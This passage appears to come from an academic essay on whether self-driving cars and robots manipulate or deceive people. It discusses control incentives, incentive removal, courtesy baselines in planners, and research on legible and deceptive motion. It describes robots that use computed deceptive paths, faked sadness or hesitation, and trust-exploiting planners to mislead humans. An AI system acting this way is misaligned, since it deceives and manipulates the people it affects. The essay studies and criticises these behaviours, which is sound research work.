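We could drop the requirement of intention. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, separates manipulating someone from being manipulated, and defines the second without reference to who or what did it. He argues that a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it, and a machine can cause an injustice without intending anything. He imagines a version of *Othello* in which Iago turns out to be a cyborg, and whatever was wrong with Othello's beliefs is still wrong with them. This account would apply to the false start if the driver has a right not to be misled. But in the merge and the slow-down, people disagree about what the driver can claim from the car, and we would have to settle that before we could say whether she was manipulated.

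If a definition of manipulation drops intention and puts nothing in its place, accidents will also count as manipulation. Suppose a faulty sensor makes a car drift towards the lane marking, and the driver in the next lane drops back. To her, this looks just like the false start, but hardly anyone would call it manipulation. For the car to manipulate her, her reaction has to be part of the reason it moved.

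Others keep the intention requirement and use a weaker word for machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Pepp and colleagues suggest technologies manipulate in a looser sense, and that Nyholm suggests they exert "manipulation-like" influence. This wording may be right, but it doesn't settle whether the driver has the same complaint against a machine as against a person. She does if manipulation is wrong because of the false belief she acted on. But if it is wrong because of the manipulator's attitude towards her, she may have a complaint only against the people who built the car, not against the car itself.

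Baron requires less even of human manipulators. On her view, people can manipulate someone by trying to get that person to do what they want while being reckless about how they do it, even if they are unaware that they are doing this. Kate Manne's example is Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents seem to be a manipulative attempt to make them feel guilty, although Joan never consciously intends that. Young children, too, can behave manipulatively before they are able to form complicated intentions. These examples weaken the case for requiring a fully formed plan to lead someone astray. But recklessness normally means disregarding a risk that one could have taken into account. A planner with no term for misleading people could not have taken that risk into account, so "reckless" describes the engineers better than the planner.

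Klenk's own account of manipulative behaviour is easier to apply to software. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024), he says that an influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and the means weren't chosen to reveal reasons to the person. The manipulator is indifferent to the person's reasons, much as a bullshitter, in Harry Frankfurt's sense, is indifferent to whether what he says is true. Klenk's examples include a website owner whose software tests different designs and automatically installs the most effective one. That design may contain deceptive features, even though the owner never meant to trick anyone. Klenk adds that we can apply the criterion to a machine by asking about the function of an influence instead of anybody's state of mind.

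Applied strictly, this criterion counts too much as manipulation. Like Cohen's comparison with operating a machine, it fits every movement that a planner selects using a model of how people respond, including the apparently polite reversing. Klenk acknowledges a similar risk for generative AI, which might turn out to be manipulative whatever it does. He also suggests detecting indifference by working out which influence the system would have used if it had aimed to reveal reasons, and comparing that with what it did.

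This comparison gives more sensible results. A car designed to show a driver why she should make room would indicate and edge over only when it was going to merge, so an ordinary merge comes close to the ideal but a false start doesn't. A delivery robot designed this way would tell the pedestrian that it had a parcel to deliver and couldn't get past, without showing a sad face. In the slow-down, the car would somehow have to let the driver know that the inner lane was moving faster, whereas the actual car causes the slowness she reacts to.

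Finally, we could blame the designer, and call an algorithm manipulative if its designer took too little care to keep it from influencing people manipulatively. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) are willing to speak of a system's intent, but insist that designers remain responsible for making it safe. Holding designers responsible seems fair for planners, because engineers add a response model so that the car can take people's reactions into account. But an engineer who knows whom to blame still needs something about the plan that she can check to decide which movements to prevent.

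### Would the plan work without the reaction?

Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This is hard to establish for a language model, because any model of the world it may have is hidden inside the network. The planners described earlier are easier to examine, since they predict the person's reaction in a separate step. An engineer can change the prediction so that the driver carries on as though the car had done nothing, then run the planner again to check whether the plan is still better than waiting.

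The answer depends on the gap. The small-gap row below uses the costs from the earlier toy example, and the other two rows are variations on it.

| Gap | Cost of cutting in if she brakes | Cost of cutting in if she keeps her speed | Cost of waiting | Does the plan need her to brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 | 5 | 8 | No |
| Medium | 5 | 7 | 8 | No, but braking helps |
| Small | 5 | 50 | 8 | Yes |

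When a self-driving car merges into a large gap, the merge succeeds whatever the driver behind does. She may still ease off the accelerator, but that is a side effect. If the gap is small, the merge is worth attempting only because she will brake, so her braking is a means of completing it.

The small-gap car even meets one proposed definition of intention, though this doesn't imply that it has a mind. Henry Ashton, drawing on criminal law, says that an AI system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result and benefits from it. The car could have waited, its sensors will register her braking, its response model predicts that she will brake, and its cost falls from 8 to 5.

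Moral philosophers have long thought that it matters whether someone is used as a means or harmed as a side effect. Warren Quinn's version of this distinction, in *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (1989), suits the merge because it doesn't require anybody to intend harm. Quinn asks whether the agent intends to involve a person because her involvement will further his purpose. If he does, and this harms her, his act is harder to justify than one that harms her equally as a side effect. The car needs the driver to brake, which is enough to involve her in Quinn's sense, even though her annoyance and lost time don't help it merge.

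Quinn also distinguishes between profiting from a person's presence and removing her as an obstacle, and thinks that profiting is worse. We can tell which is happening by deleting the driver from the model. In the merge, the car would do at least as well on an empty road, so she is an obstacle. The same is true of the pedestrian in the plea. But suppose a car gets a driver to stop where she shields it from the traffic behind her. The car would do worse without her, and she could complain that it was using her as a barrier.

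### Control incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formalises the idea that a system gains by controlling something. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One node represents the agent's decision, others its utility (what it is trying to maximise), and the rest things in the world, such as the driver's speed. In one example, a system chooses posts for a user and scores points for clicks. It can earn clicks by showing posts that suit her present opinions, or by using polarising posts to make her opinions more predictable.

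The agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if it can change its utility by way of $X$. More exactly, for every optimal policy, there must be a situation that can arise and an alternative decision $d$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U_{X_d}\big] \neq \mathbb{E}\big[U\big]$$

where both expectations take into account what the agent observes in that situation. $U$ is its utility under the optimal policy. $U_{X_d}$ is what it would get if it made the same decision but $X$ took the value that it would have had under $d$. In the small-gap merge, let $X$ be the driver's speed and $d$ be waiting. Utility is minus the cost, so $U$ is −5. If the car cuts in but she drives as she would have if it had waited, its utility is −50. The two differ, so the car has a control incentive on her speed. With a large gap, both figures are −5 and there is no such incentive.

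Under this definition, an agent can have an incentive to control only what it can affect. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) introduced this restriction in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* because, under an earlier definition, a chess program had an incentive to control whether its opponent resigned immediately, even if it could not affect this.

An engineer can use a causal diagram to look for possible incentives without any numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on $X$ exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to utility. This test is too crude for driving, because the car's movement affects the driver's speed, which affects the risk of a collision, so the path exists whether the gap is large or small.

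A robot can have a control incentive without needing the person's reaction. In the medium-gap merge, the car has a control incentive because her braking saves it 2, but it would have cut in without that saving. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) separates such incentives from intention, which concerns why the agent chose its policy. On this account, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome is instrumental in achieving utility.

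### Removing the incentive

If a planner shouldn't use people's reactions, engineers can try to remove its incentive to do so. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes marking part of the world as "delicate", meaning it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. When the agent scores an action, it then assumes that the delicate part will develop as it would under some default action.

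In one example, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the path, and the robot can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him in and collects the 10 points. If the person's position is marked as delicate, the agent scores each route as if he stayed on the path, which makes the short way worthless, so it goes the long way. If he falls into the river for some other reason, it takes the short way. A penalty for pushing would also work here, but the method is meant for cases where nobody knows how to write the penalty.

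To apply the method to the toy merge, we can mark the driver's speed as delicate and make waiting the default. The planner must then assume that she will keep her speed, so it waits, as the older planners did. This prevents the car from using her braking, but it also brings back the freezing-robot problem.

A planner that ignores how its car's movements affect other drivers could be dangerous without other safeguards. Some drivers speed up to close a gap when they see a car edging over, and a planner that doesn't account for this may cut in when it shouldn't. A cautious engineer would check that the plan is safe both with the driver's default reaction and with the one she expects.

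Removing an agent's incentive to influence people does not remove the influence. Farquhar and colleagues also tested their method for removing such incentives on a simulated recommendation system. Users' preferences drifted less than under ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy. They still drifted because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Similarly, a car that gains nothing from frightening cyclists may still frighten them. The method makes an agent safe only if the agent's side effects on what the method is meant to protect, such as users' preferences, are unlikely to be bad, which Farquhar and colleagues admit is hard to prove.

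### Relying on a reaction without manipulating

The test shows when a plan uses somebody's reaction, but people rely on one another's reactions all the time. A pedestrian who steps onto a zebra crossing in front of an approaching car needs the driver to brake. His braking is a means for her to get across, but she hasn't manipulated him. Drivers who take turns where two lanes become one depend on each other in the same way. So failing the test doesn't by itself make the small-gap merge manipulation.

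Carroll and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI systems in general. Counting all intentional influence as manipulation, as some researchers have proposed, would include software that orders maths exercises to help pupils learn more, even though that software is useful only because it influences them. Carroll and colleagues instead characterise manipulation by incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They don't combine these into a definition, because each has problems. An incentive may exist without the system acting on it. There is no agreed way to measure intent, but if intent weren't required, a harmful action that a system tried once at random could count as manipulation. Whether an outcome is harmful depends on contested values and on what we compare it with.

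They think covertness is probably necessary, but it is unclear what the person has to be unaware of. A driver may not know how the planner works, or even that the car is driverless, but that alone doesn't make an ordinary merge a trick. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of chatbots, gives a narrower answer by defining AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from her. The same idea applies to a driver, although she is a bystander rather than a user. She can see that the car is trying to get into her lane when it merges, but when it slows down, she probably can't tell that it is trying to make her leave.

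We can also make the opposite change, so that the robot predicts the person will do what it needs whatever it does. The car would still cut in, because it has to get into the lane. But it would have no reason to make the false start or to brake in the slow-down, and the delivery robot would have no reason to look sad. Those actions are useful only for the reactions they produce. This test separates the merge from the other three cases, but it doesn't identify manipulation, because indicating before a real turn isn't manipulative, even though it too is useful only for its effect on other people.

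## When does a robot's movement or manner mislead people?

Indicating before a real turn informs other drivers of what the car will do, whereas the false start misleads them. People also predict a robot's next action from how it moves, even without an indicator or screen. Roboticists can estimate what an observer will believe after seeing a given movement, and a robot can use that estimate to inform people or to mislead them.

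### Legible motion

Legible motion lets an observer tell early and correctly what a robot is about to do. When a robot arm reaches for one of two bottles on a table, a person watching expects it to move efficiently, so if the hand heads left, she infers that it is going for the left-hand bottle. The robot's software can calculate what she would infer from each possible path and choose one that makes the true goal look likely early on.

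A common model of the observer, which Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) use in *Deceptive robot motion*, gives the probability she assigns to a goal $G$ once the hand has moved from its start $S$ to a point $Q$:

$$P(G \mid S \to Q) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\big(-[\,C(S \to Q) + V_G(Q) - V_G(S)\,]\big)\,P(G)$$

Here $C(S \to Q)$ is the cost of the path so far, $V_G$ is the lowest cost of reaching the goal from a given point, $P(G)$ is the probability she gave the goal beforehand, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The expression in square brackets is the size of the detour. The larger the detour the robot would have taken to reach a goal, the less likely that goal looks.

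Suppose reaching either bottle directly takes 10 units of effort. The hand moves straight towards the left-hand bottle, and after 4 units it needs 6 more to reach that bottle or 7 to reach the right-hand one. It has made no detour if it is going to the left bottle and a detour of 1 if it is going to the right, so an observer who began undecided is 73 per cent confident that it is going to the left. If the hand had swung wider, the remaining effort after 4 units might have been 6.5 for the left bottle and 8 for the right. The detours would then be 0.5 and 2, and her confidence would be 82 per cent. The wider path is slightly less efficient but makes the goal clearer, so a planner that rewards legibility may choose it. Such planners usually give more weight to her belief early in the movement, when it is most useful to her.

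*Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions* (Geldenbott and Leung, 2024) describes a planner that achieves something similar without modelling anyone's beliefs. It penalises movements more the later they come, so a robot that has to turn to avoid someone turns early, showing which side it will pass on.

Both methods can fail if the observer has a poor view. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* that earlier algorithms assumed an observer who could see everything the robot did, whereas people see it from one place. A drift that is obvious from above may be hard to see in a wing mirror.

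### The same calculation in reverse

Now suppose the arm wants the right-hand bottle. If it swings left in the same way, the observer will be only 18 per cent confident of the truth. A planner can look for such paths by minimising the quantity that a legible planner maximises, namely the probability of the true goal added up over the whole movement:

$$\min_{\text{path}} \int P(G_{\text{true}} \mid \text{path up to time } t)\, dt$$

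When a robot has only two possible goals, hiding the real one means moving in a way that suggests the other. *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion* (2014) introduced this method, and the longer 2015 version reports seven studies of it.

Dragan and colleagues first asked six people to draw deceptive paths for a dot on a screen. In 67 per cent of cases, the participants exaggerated the movement towards the wrong goal. A computed path exaggerated in much the same way, and in an online test with 234 people it fooled viewers far more often than a straight line did. A robot arm using the same method also deceived people. When it finally turned towards its real target, a different bottle, some of them explained the change away, for instance by supposing that the arm was only adjusting its angle.

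In another study, twelve people played a game in which they had to guess which bottle the robot would take and grab it first. After two honest practice rounds, the robot made a deceptive movement. Seven players thought the robot had deceived them intentionally. Of the other five, three blamed the odd movement on the mechanics of the arm. On average, the players trusted the robot less afterwards, though one who recognised the deception did not, because the robot had broken no rule. The sample is very small, but the three players' explanation makes it more plausible that a driver who has dropped back for a false start would assume that something had prevented the merge.

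Such tricks are best suited to games. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) describes a robot that imitates the ice cream sellers who repeatedly pull the cone away from a customer's hand. One of the robot's design aims is to keep the deception playful and socially acceptable. Unlike the driver in the false start, a customer at such a stall can see that it is a game.

Dragan and colleagues observe that a robot that can compute deceptive motion can also measure how deceptive its ordinary motion is, and so avoid misleading people by accident. For example, an engineer could run the observer model on a car's planned drift towards the lane marking. If the model gave a high probability to a merge that the car was not going to make, the planner could reject the plan without anyone having to decide whether the car intended to deceive.

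### Do people on the move respond to these signals?

Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, studied people walking towards a robot, who may be less able than viewers of a video to give it their full attention. Forty-five participants walked back and forth along a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long, putting stickers on a pad at each end, while a wheeled robot came towards them head-on. Each participant encountered five versions of the robot's planner. One made the robot's destination legible, one had no legibility term, and three signalled the side on which the robot would pass. Of those three, one chose a side at random and kept to it, while the other two adapted to the person's movements.

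For each encounter, Goyal and colleagues calculated when the person and the robot were securely on course to pass at least 0.8 metres apart. With no legibility term, this happened 0.28 seconds before their closest approach. Signalling the robot's destination did not help (0.08 seconds), but signalling which side it would pass on raised the lead time to between 1.16 and 1.63 seconds.

In the second study, another 45 people listened to a recorded passage and answered questions about it on a phone while they walked. The figure was 0.81 seconds without legibility and 1.78 and 2.35 seconds with the two adaptive planners. Goyal and colleagues had predicted that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones, but the data did not support this. Legible motion still seemed to help distracted people, although their ratings of the robot no longer differed significantly between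 planners.

The researchers added this timing analysis after the experiment, and the timings are an imperfect measure of how well people read the robot. A robot that moves aside early increases the distance on its own, and the planners that signalled a passing side also did more of the avoiding. The participants' own accounts don't settle the question either, because even in the first study, their answers about whether they could quickly and accurately tell where the robot was going did not differ significantly between planners.

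If people do adjust to a robot's movements without forming a clear opinion of them, misleading movements would probably work on them too. This is an inference, since neither study included a misleading robot, but it is worrying in the case of the false start, because many drivers are thinking about something else. The results also suggest that a robot needs to be honest about its immediate movements. Pedestrians needed to know which way the robot would pass them, and they could learn little about that from its destination. Similarly, a car might make it clear which exit it is heading for and still mislead a driver about what it will do in the next three seconds.

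A robot's movement can be an honest signal of its plan even if the robot later changes course. The two adaptive planners changed sides if the person's movements called for it. A robot that leans left and then switches because the person has also gone that way has not deceived her, because the lean was a fair guide to what it would have done if she had gone the other way.

### Planners that profit from trust

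A robot can also mislead someone about its goals or abilities. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, imagine a person and a robot setting a table. Both want plates on the table, but each would rather the other carried them. The person doesn't know how hard carrying plates is for the robot, so she has to infer this from what it does. If the robot could easily bring two plates but brings only one, she concludes that carrying more would be hard for it and fetches the rest herself.

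Losey and Sadigh call her a trusting human because she assumes that the robot acts as it would if she already knew its goals. She therefore never considers that it might have brought one plate to influence her. In their two-round version, the robot and the person can each carry up to two plates per round, but they can't both carry at once. Each gets 1 point for every plate on the table at the end, whoever carried it. For carrying $u$ plates in a round, the robot loses $0.2u^2$ points and the person loses $0.25u^2$.

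| What the person believes | Robot carries | Person carries | Robot's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She knows the robot's costs | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| She doesn't know them and trusts the robot | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

By misleading her, the robot gains 0.4 and she loses 2. One plate fewer reaches the table as well.

The robot's planner treats the person's belief about the robot's costs as part of the state of the world, alongside the number of plates on the table. Each action changes that belief, and the belief affects what she does next. An ordinary search for the highest score therefore finds the action that misleads her, even though nobody programmed the robot to deceive.

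A more suspicious person would consider that the robot might be trying to influence her, but whether this protects her depends on what else she knows. If she is already fairly confident that carrying is easy for the robot, one plate doesn't change her mind and the robot ends up carrying all four, but if she has little idea how hard carrying is for it, she is misled anyway. This is a reason not to leave the problem to bystanders, who usually know very little about the robots they meet.

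In their simplest form, the merging planners described earlier lack this feature. They assume that the driver responds to the car's whole plan as though she knew it. A driver who knew that the car was about to straighten up would not drop back, so such a planner would gain nothing from a false start over the second or so that it plans ahead. A false start becomes useful when an engineer improves the response model so that the modelled driver reacts, as real drivers do, to what the car's movement so far leads her to expect. A more realistic model of people can therefore make a planner more deceptive unless its cost function discourages deception.

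Misleading someone doesn't always leave her worse off. In a simulation by Losey and Sadigh, a simulated person and a robot push a table towards a goal. The robot first pulls it the wrong way, which convinces her that the task is a low priority for it, and she takes over. Both did better than when the robot pushed helpfully from the start. The simulated person learned exactly as the robot's planner assumed, and the advantage could disappear when she didn't.

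The researchers also asked ten volunteers to balance a pole on a moving cart on a computer screen, with help from a robot that sometimes unbalanced it at the start to get them more involved. The volunteers did more of the work, although the pole stayed upright for less of the time. They felt they understood this robot about as well as a straightforwardly helpful one, but they tended to think, wrongly, that keeping the pole upright was not one of its goals. They were partly right to suspect a different objective, since the robot was also meant to get them to take part. The study shows that such behaviour can mislead people, but it doesn't show that a planner would produce it, because the researchers chose the unbalancing rule by hand.

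### Sad faces, hesitation and politeness

Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, divides robot deception into three kinds. A robot may misrepresent the world outside it, appear to have an inner state or capacity that it lacks, or hide one that it has. The plate-carrying robot hides its ability to carry two plates, so it belongs to the third kind, which Danaher regards as a form of betrayal. The sad face in the plea suggests a feeling that the robot presumably lacks. According to AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie* (2024), Andres Rosero and his colleagues presented the public with examples of all three kinds, set in medical, cleaning and retail work, and found that people's acceptance of a robot's lie depended on its kind.

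Danaher worries less than many critics about robots that appear to have feelings. His view, which he calls ethical behaviourism, is roughly that consistent outward behaviour is all the evidence we need to treat something as having an inner state. On this view, a robot that behaved like a sad creature in every relevant respect would not be deceiving anyone. But even a behaviourist can call the pleading robot's sadness a pretence, because it appears when a pedestrian blocks the way and disappears when she moves, and nothing else in the robot's behaviour supports it.

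A robot can also fake hesitation. Some of the people who designed deceptive paths for Dragan and colleagues said that a slow robot looks unsure where it is going. Slowness is a fair signal when a delivery robot creeps forward because its planner hasn't yet found a clear path. But the robot misleads people if it has already chosen its path and creeps so that they will think it is unsure, take pity on it and clear the way.

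Politeness is usually less misleading. A pedestrian who hears "excuse me, please" from a robot learns that it is trying to get past, and she needn't believe that it respects her. A driver who thought the reversing car in the 2016 simulations was considerate would be wrong about its character, but she would be acting on her true belief that it was letting her go first. A pedestrian who responds to the plea may instead be acting on a false belief about the robot.

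Social cues from robots change what people do. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, a participant hears a group of actors give an obviously wrong answer to an easy question. When researchers replaced the actors with robots, participants sometimes went along with the robots against their own judgement, especially when the task was ambiguous. Robots in the room influenced them more than virtual characters did. These experiments give little idea of how well the plea would work, because stepping aside out of pity is different from agreeing about an answer. The plea could even backfire. *Scammed by Robots* (2025) cites evidence that people often see robots as outsiders, which can make people less cooperative.

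Lacey and Caudwell, who study the design of household robots, object to a milder form of the same appeal. They argue that making robots cute and baby-like exploits people's affection to hold their attention and gather more data about them. If they are right, a robot can manipulate people through its appearance before it asks them for anything.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that a robot can deceive people even if nobody intends it to, because what matters is whether they come to believe something false. They consider such deception wrong when it harms individuals or society. This view avoids having to find an intention in a planner, and it explains why the apparently polite reversing is harmless. It also implies that a single plea does little wrong, since it delays the pedestrian by only a few seconds. Any serious harm would come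 from the practice as a whole, for example if people who had stepped aside for hundreds of robots that appeared sad became slower to respond to real distress, but there is little reason yet to think this would happen.

Their criterion is less convincing when people gain from being misled, as the simulated person at the table does. A real person in her place might well resent being tricked into taking over.

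### Is it better to push openly than to mislead?

If misleading someone is objectionable apart from the harm it does, then an openly assertive robot may treat a person better than a deceptive one that harms her less. Suppose that braking for the small-gap merge harms the driver by 4, as before, and dropping back for the false start harms her by only 2. Many people would prefer the merge, even though the false start is the lesser wrong if only harm counts. During the merge, the driver can see what the car is trying to do and how, so she can object if she thinks it rude, whereas after a false start she may not realise that there is anything to object to.

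False starts also make an important signal less reliable, and drivers who can't safely wait to see what the car does can't easily protect themselves by ignoring it. In the last of their studies, Dragan and colleagues tried to fool the same people six times with a dot on a screen. The exaggerated path fooled everyone at first but worked much less well by the end. Those people lost nothing by guessing wrong, but a driver who ignores a real merge has a near-collision, which counts as a loss of 60. If she can't safely wait, dropping back makes sense as long as more than one such movement in thirty is genuine, so cars could bluff most of the time and she would still have to give way. If she can safely wait and brake later, at a loss of 4, she needs to drop back early only when more than half are genuine.

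But an assertive merge can still mislead the other driver, since the car may be ready to back off if she holds her speed. If she knew this, she might not brake. If the car moves over so decisively that it seems certain to merge whatever she does, it gives her a false impression of how committed it is, even though it really is trying to merge. To be fully open, it would have to edge over in a way that looked like a request for as long as it was still ready to back off.

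Openness doesn't make a dangerous manoeuvre safe either. If the merge made her brake so hard that she was worse off by 40, while the false start made her ease off the accelerator and left her worse off by 1, it would be strange to tell her that merging was the better way to treat her. The preference for honest pushing is plausible when the two options are similarly bad for her, and it weakens as the honest option gets worse.

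## How much worse off does the robot leave someone, and compared with what?

To say that a merge leaves a driver worse off by 4 or by 40, we have to compare it with something else that could have happened, called the baseline. The earlier examples compared cutting in with waiting. But a car that waits may still be in the driver's way, so we could instead compare the merge with an empty road, or with the car doing everything it could for her. The choice of baseline can determine whether the merge leaves her worse off at all.

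### The courtesy term

Sun and colleagues build this comparison into the planner. Their car minimises its own cost plus a penalty for leaving the human driver worse off than the baseline:

$$C_{\text{total}}(u_R) = C_{\text{self}}(u_R) + \lambda \max\big(0,\; C_H(u_R) - b\big)$$

Here $C_{\text{self}}(u_R)$ is the robot's cost for the plan $u_R$, $C_H(u_R)$ is the driver's cost when she makes her best response to it, and $b$ is her cost in the baseline. The courtesy weight $\lambda$ is zero or positive, and at zero the car is purely selfish. The "max" penalizes the car for raising her cost above the baseline but does not reward it for lowering her cost below the baseline.

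Sun and colleagues justify this asymmetry with prospect theory, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's account of how people judge outcomes, in which losses weigh more than gains of the same size. This supports giving losses extra weight but not ignoring gains, which still matter to people in the theory. With this formula, a car that is already meeting the baseline won't give up even a moment of its own time to save the driver a long delay. They also use a baseline because a car penalised for all of the driver's inconvenience would be penalised even for inconvenience it hadn't caused, which might make it too cautious.

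They consider three baselines:

1. **The robot is absent.** The driver does as well as she can on a road without the car.
2. **The robot is wholly helpful.** The planner works out which movements by the car and the driver together would make her cost as low as possible.
3. **The robot continues as before.** The car repeats its last control input, for instance by holding its speed, and she does as well as she can around it.

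Sun and colleagues call the first baseline very generous, because the car is in fact on the road. They introduce the third because the car may have a passenger, whose needs also count.

### A worked example

In the small-gap merge, we can add 10 to each of the driver's costs to account for the ordinary burdens of driving in traffic. Cutting in then costs the robot 5 and the driver 14, while waiting costs the robot 8 and the driver 10.

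Suppose also that a van is about to pull out in front of her. Without the robot car, the van would still pull out, and her cost would be 10. A wholly helpful robot car would hold the van back, reducing her cost to 8. The robot car has also been crowding the line between the lanes. If it kept doing this, she would have to slow down, and her cost would be 13.

| Baseline | Her cost in the baseline | Penalty for cutting in | Penalty for waiting | Total for cutting in | Total for waiting | Weight above which the car waits |
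|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot absent | 10 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 8 | 0.75 |
| Robot wholly helpful | 8 | 6 | 2 | 11 | 10 | 0.75 |
| Robot continuing as before | 13 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 3 |

The penalties and totals assume a courtesy weight of 1. At that weight, the car waits under the first two baselines and cuts in under the third. To make it wait under the third, an engineer would have to weight the driver's losses more than three times as heavily as the car's own.

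### What the baseline changes

Two of the baselines in the table give the same switching weight even though they differ by 2. Sun and colleagues don't discuss why, but the reason follows from their formula. In any given situation, $b$ is the same number whichever plan the car is considering. If her cost is at least $b$ under every plan, the "max" never has any effect and the total is simply

$$C_{\text{self}}(u_R) + \lambda\, C_H(u_R) - \lambda b$$

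Subtracting the same amount from every plan's cost doesn't change which plan the car chooses, so the car behaves as though it had no baseline and weighed her whole cost.

This always happens under the wholly helpful baseline, because no plan can leave her better off than the one that is best for her. The second baseline therefore produces the planner that Sun and colleagues wanted to avoid. Their worry was partly misplaced, though. If a traffic jam harms her equally whatever the car does, penalizing the car for it doesn't change the car's behaviour.

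A baseline affects the choice only if it is higher than her cost under some available plan, because part of her loss then goes uncounted. In the example, when $b$ is at least 10 but below 14, the car waits only if the weight is above $3/(14-b)$. This threshold is 0.75 when $b$ is 10, 1.5 when it is 12 and 3 when it is 13. Once $b$ reaches 14, the car cuts in at any weight.

The third baseline therefore has the unpleasant consequence that the car's earlier aggression towards the driver reduces its obligation to her now. The car cuts in because it was already crowding her. If it had been keeping well inside its own lane, continuing as before would have given her a cost of only 10, and at a weight of 1 the car would have waited.

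This can happen without the planner aiming for it. Suppose the car swerves towards her lane to avoid a pothole. When it plans again a tenth of a second later, the baseline is what it was just doing, moving towards her lane, so it already includes much of her braking. The car now incurs little or no courtesy penalty for completing the merge, and it isn't rewarded for backing off. A planner that looked further ahead could learn to crowd people first because this reduces the penalty for merging later.

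The other two baselines also leave out some of the past, since all three start from the cars' present positions and speeds. If the car has already made her slow down, the planner calculates how well she could do from her reduced speed, and never counts the speed she has already lost against the car. However, only the first two baselines compare her outcome with how she would do if she had a clear run from that point on.

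*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) also uses the robot-absent baseline, here to choose routes for driverless cars. Each car tries to minimise its own travel time plus a weighted "marginal cost", which the software finds by simulating the traffic with and without the car and adding up the differences in everyone else's travel time. The formula has no "max", so a minute saved for one driver cancels a minute lost by another. The simulation without the car gives the same result whichever route the car would have taken. If the other vehicles' routes are fixed, the baseline therefore again has no effect on the decision, and the car chooses as though it weighed everyone's travel time directly. The subtraction may still help the software learn, because it separates one car's effect from the rest of the traffic.

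### What courteous cars did in simulation

In Sun and colleagues' simulated lane changes, all three baselines are the same because the driver carries on undisturbed in each, so only the courtesy weight affects the result. As that weight rose, the robot car left a larger gap when it merged in front of her and she braked less, until the gap was large enough for her to keep her speed. When both cars started slightly faster, the courteous car slowed down and merged behind her. At the intersection where the selfish car had turned left across her path, the courteous car waited in the middle until she had passed.

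The choice of baseline changes what the courteous car does when the driver wants to turn right and the car is approaching from her left, going straight on. If the car were absent or wholly helpful, she could turn at once. If it kept its speed, she would have to slow down. Under the first two baselines, the car brakes and lets her go first. Under the third, it goes first, since keeping its speed leaves her no worse off than the baseline, and braking would only make it do worse on its own objective.

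The third baseline may give the right answer here. If the car has right of way, many people would say it can drive on without owing her anything. The robot-absent baseline seems too demanding, because it would require the car to make up for being on the road at all.

In the last simulation, an obstacle blocks the robot car's lane, so the car has to use the oncoming lane to get past. The selfish car pulls out and makes an oncoming driver brake, while the courteous one waits for her. Sun and colleagues then added a third car behind the robot. With the wholly helpful baseline and a high enough courtesy weight, the robot car backed up to block the third car until the oncoming driver had passed safely, then drove around the obstacle. They concede that this may not be practical on real roads.

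The worked example shows why the helpful baseline produces such behaviour. Suppose the robot can hold the van back at a cost of 9 to itself, which reduces the driver's cost to 8. With a courtesy weight of 1 and the helpful baseline, the robot does so, because the total is 9 for holding the van back, 10 for waiting and 11 for cutting in. Under the robot-absent baseline, it waits whatever the courtesy weight, because waiting costs it 8 and incurs no penalty.

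Sun and colleagues had the robot car show courtesy only to the oncoming driver, and they thought of the third car as another machine with a lower priority. If someone were riding in the third car, that person would be delayed for the driver's benefit, and the robot car's cost function would not include the delay. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a car often cannot be courteous to everyone.

### What highway data can show

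Sun and colleagues also tested whether human drivers are courteous in this sense. They took 153 left lane changes from video of Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California, and inferred two cost functions from the drivers' movements in 100 of them. One contained only selfish features: speed, comfort, distance from the target lane and distance from other cars. The other added the courtesy term. The researchers then used each cost function to plan the remaining 53 lane changes and compared the results with what the drivers had done.

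The courteous cost function produced paths closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind. The better match on the 53 new lane changes is the important result, because adding a term can improve the fit to the original 100 even if the term reflects nothing about how people drive.

But this doesn't show that the drivers cared about each other. A driver who leaves a large gap also protects himself from a collision, and the simple safety feature may not have fully captured this. The fitted weights are also hard to interpret. Adding courtesy cut the weight on keeping to the speed limit to about a hundredth of its former value and increased the weight on avoiding jerky acceleration more than a hundredfold, both relative to the weight on reaching the target lane. So we can't treat the fitted courtesy weight as a measure of how considerate people are.

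The sample also contains only lane changes, so it leaves out cases where a driver stayed in his lane out of consideration for someone else. If the baselines usually agree about lane changes, as they did in the simulations, we can't tell from the data which of them human drivers use.

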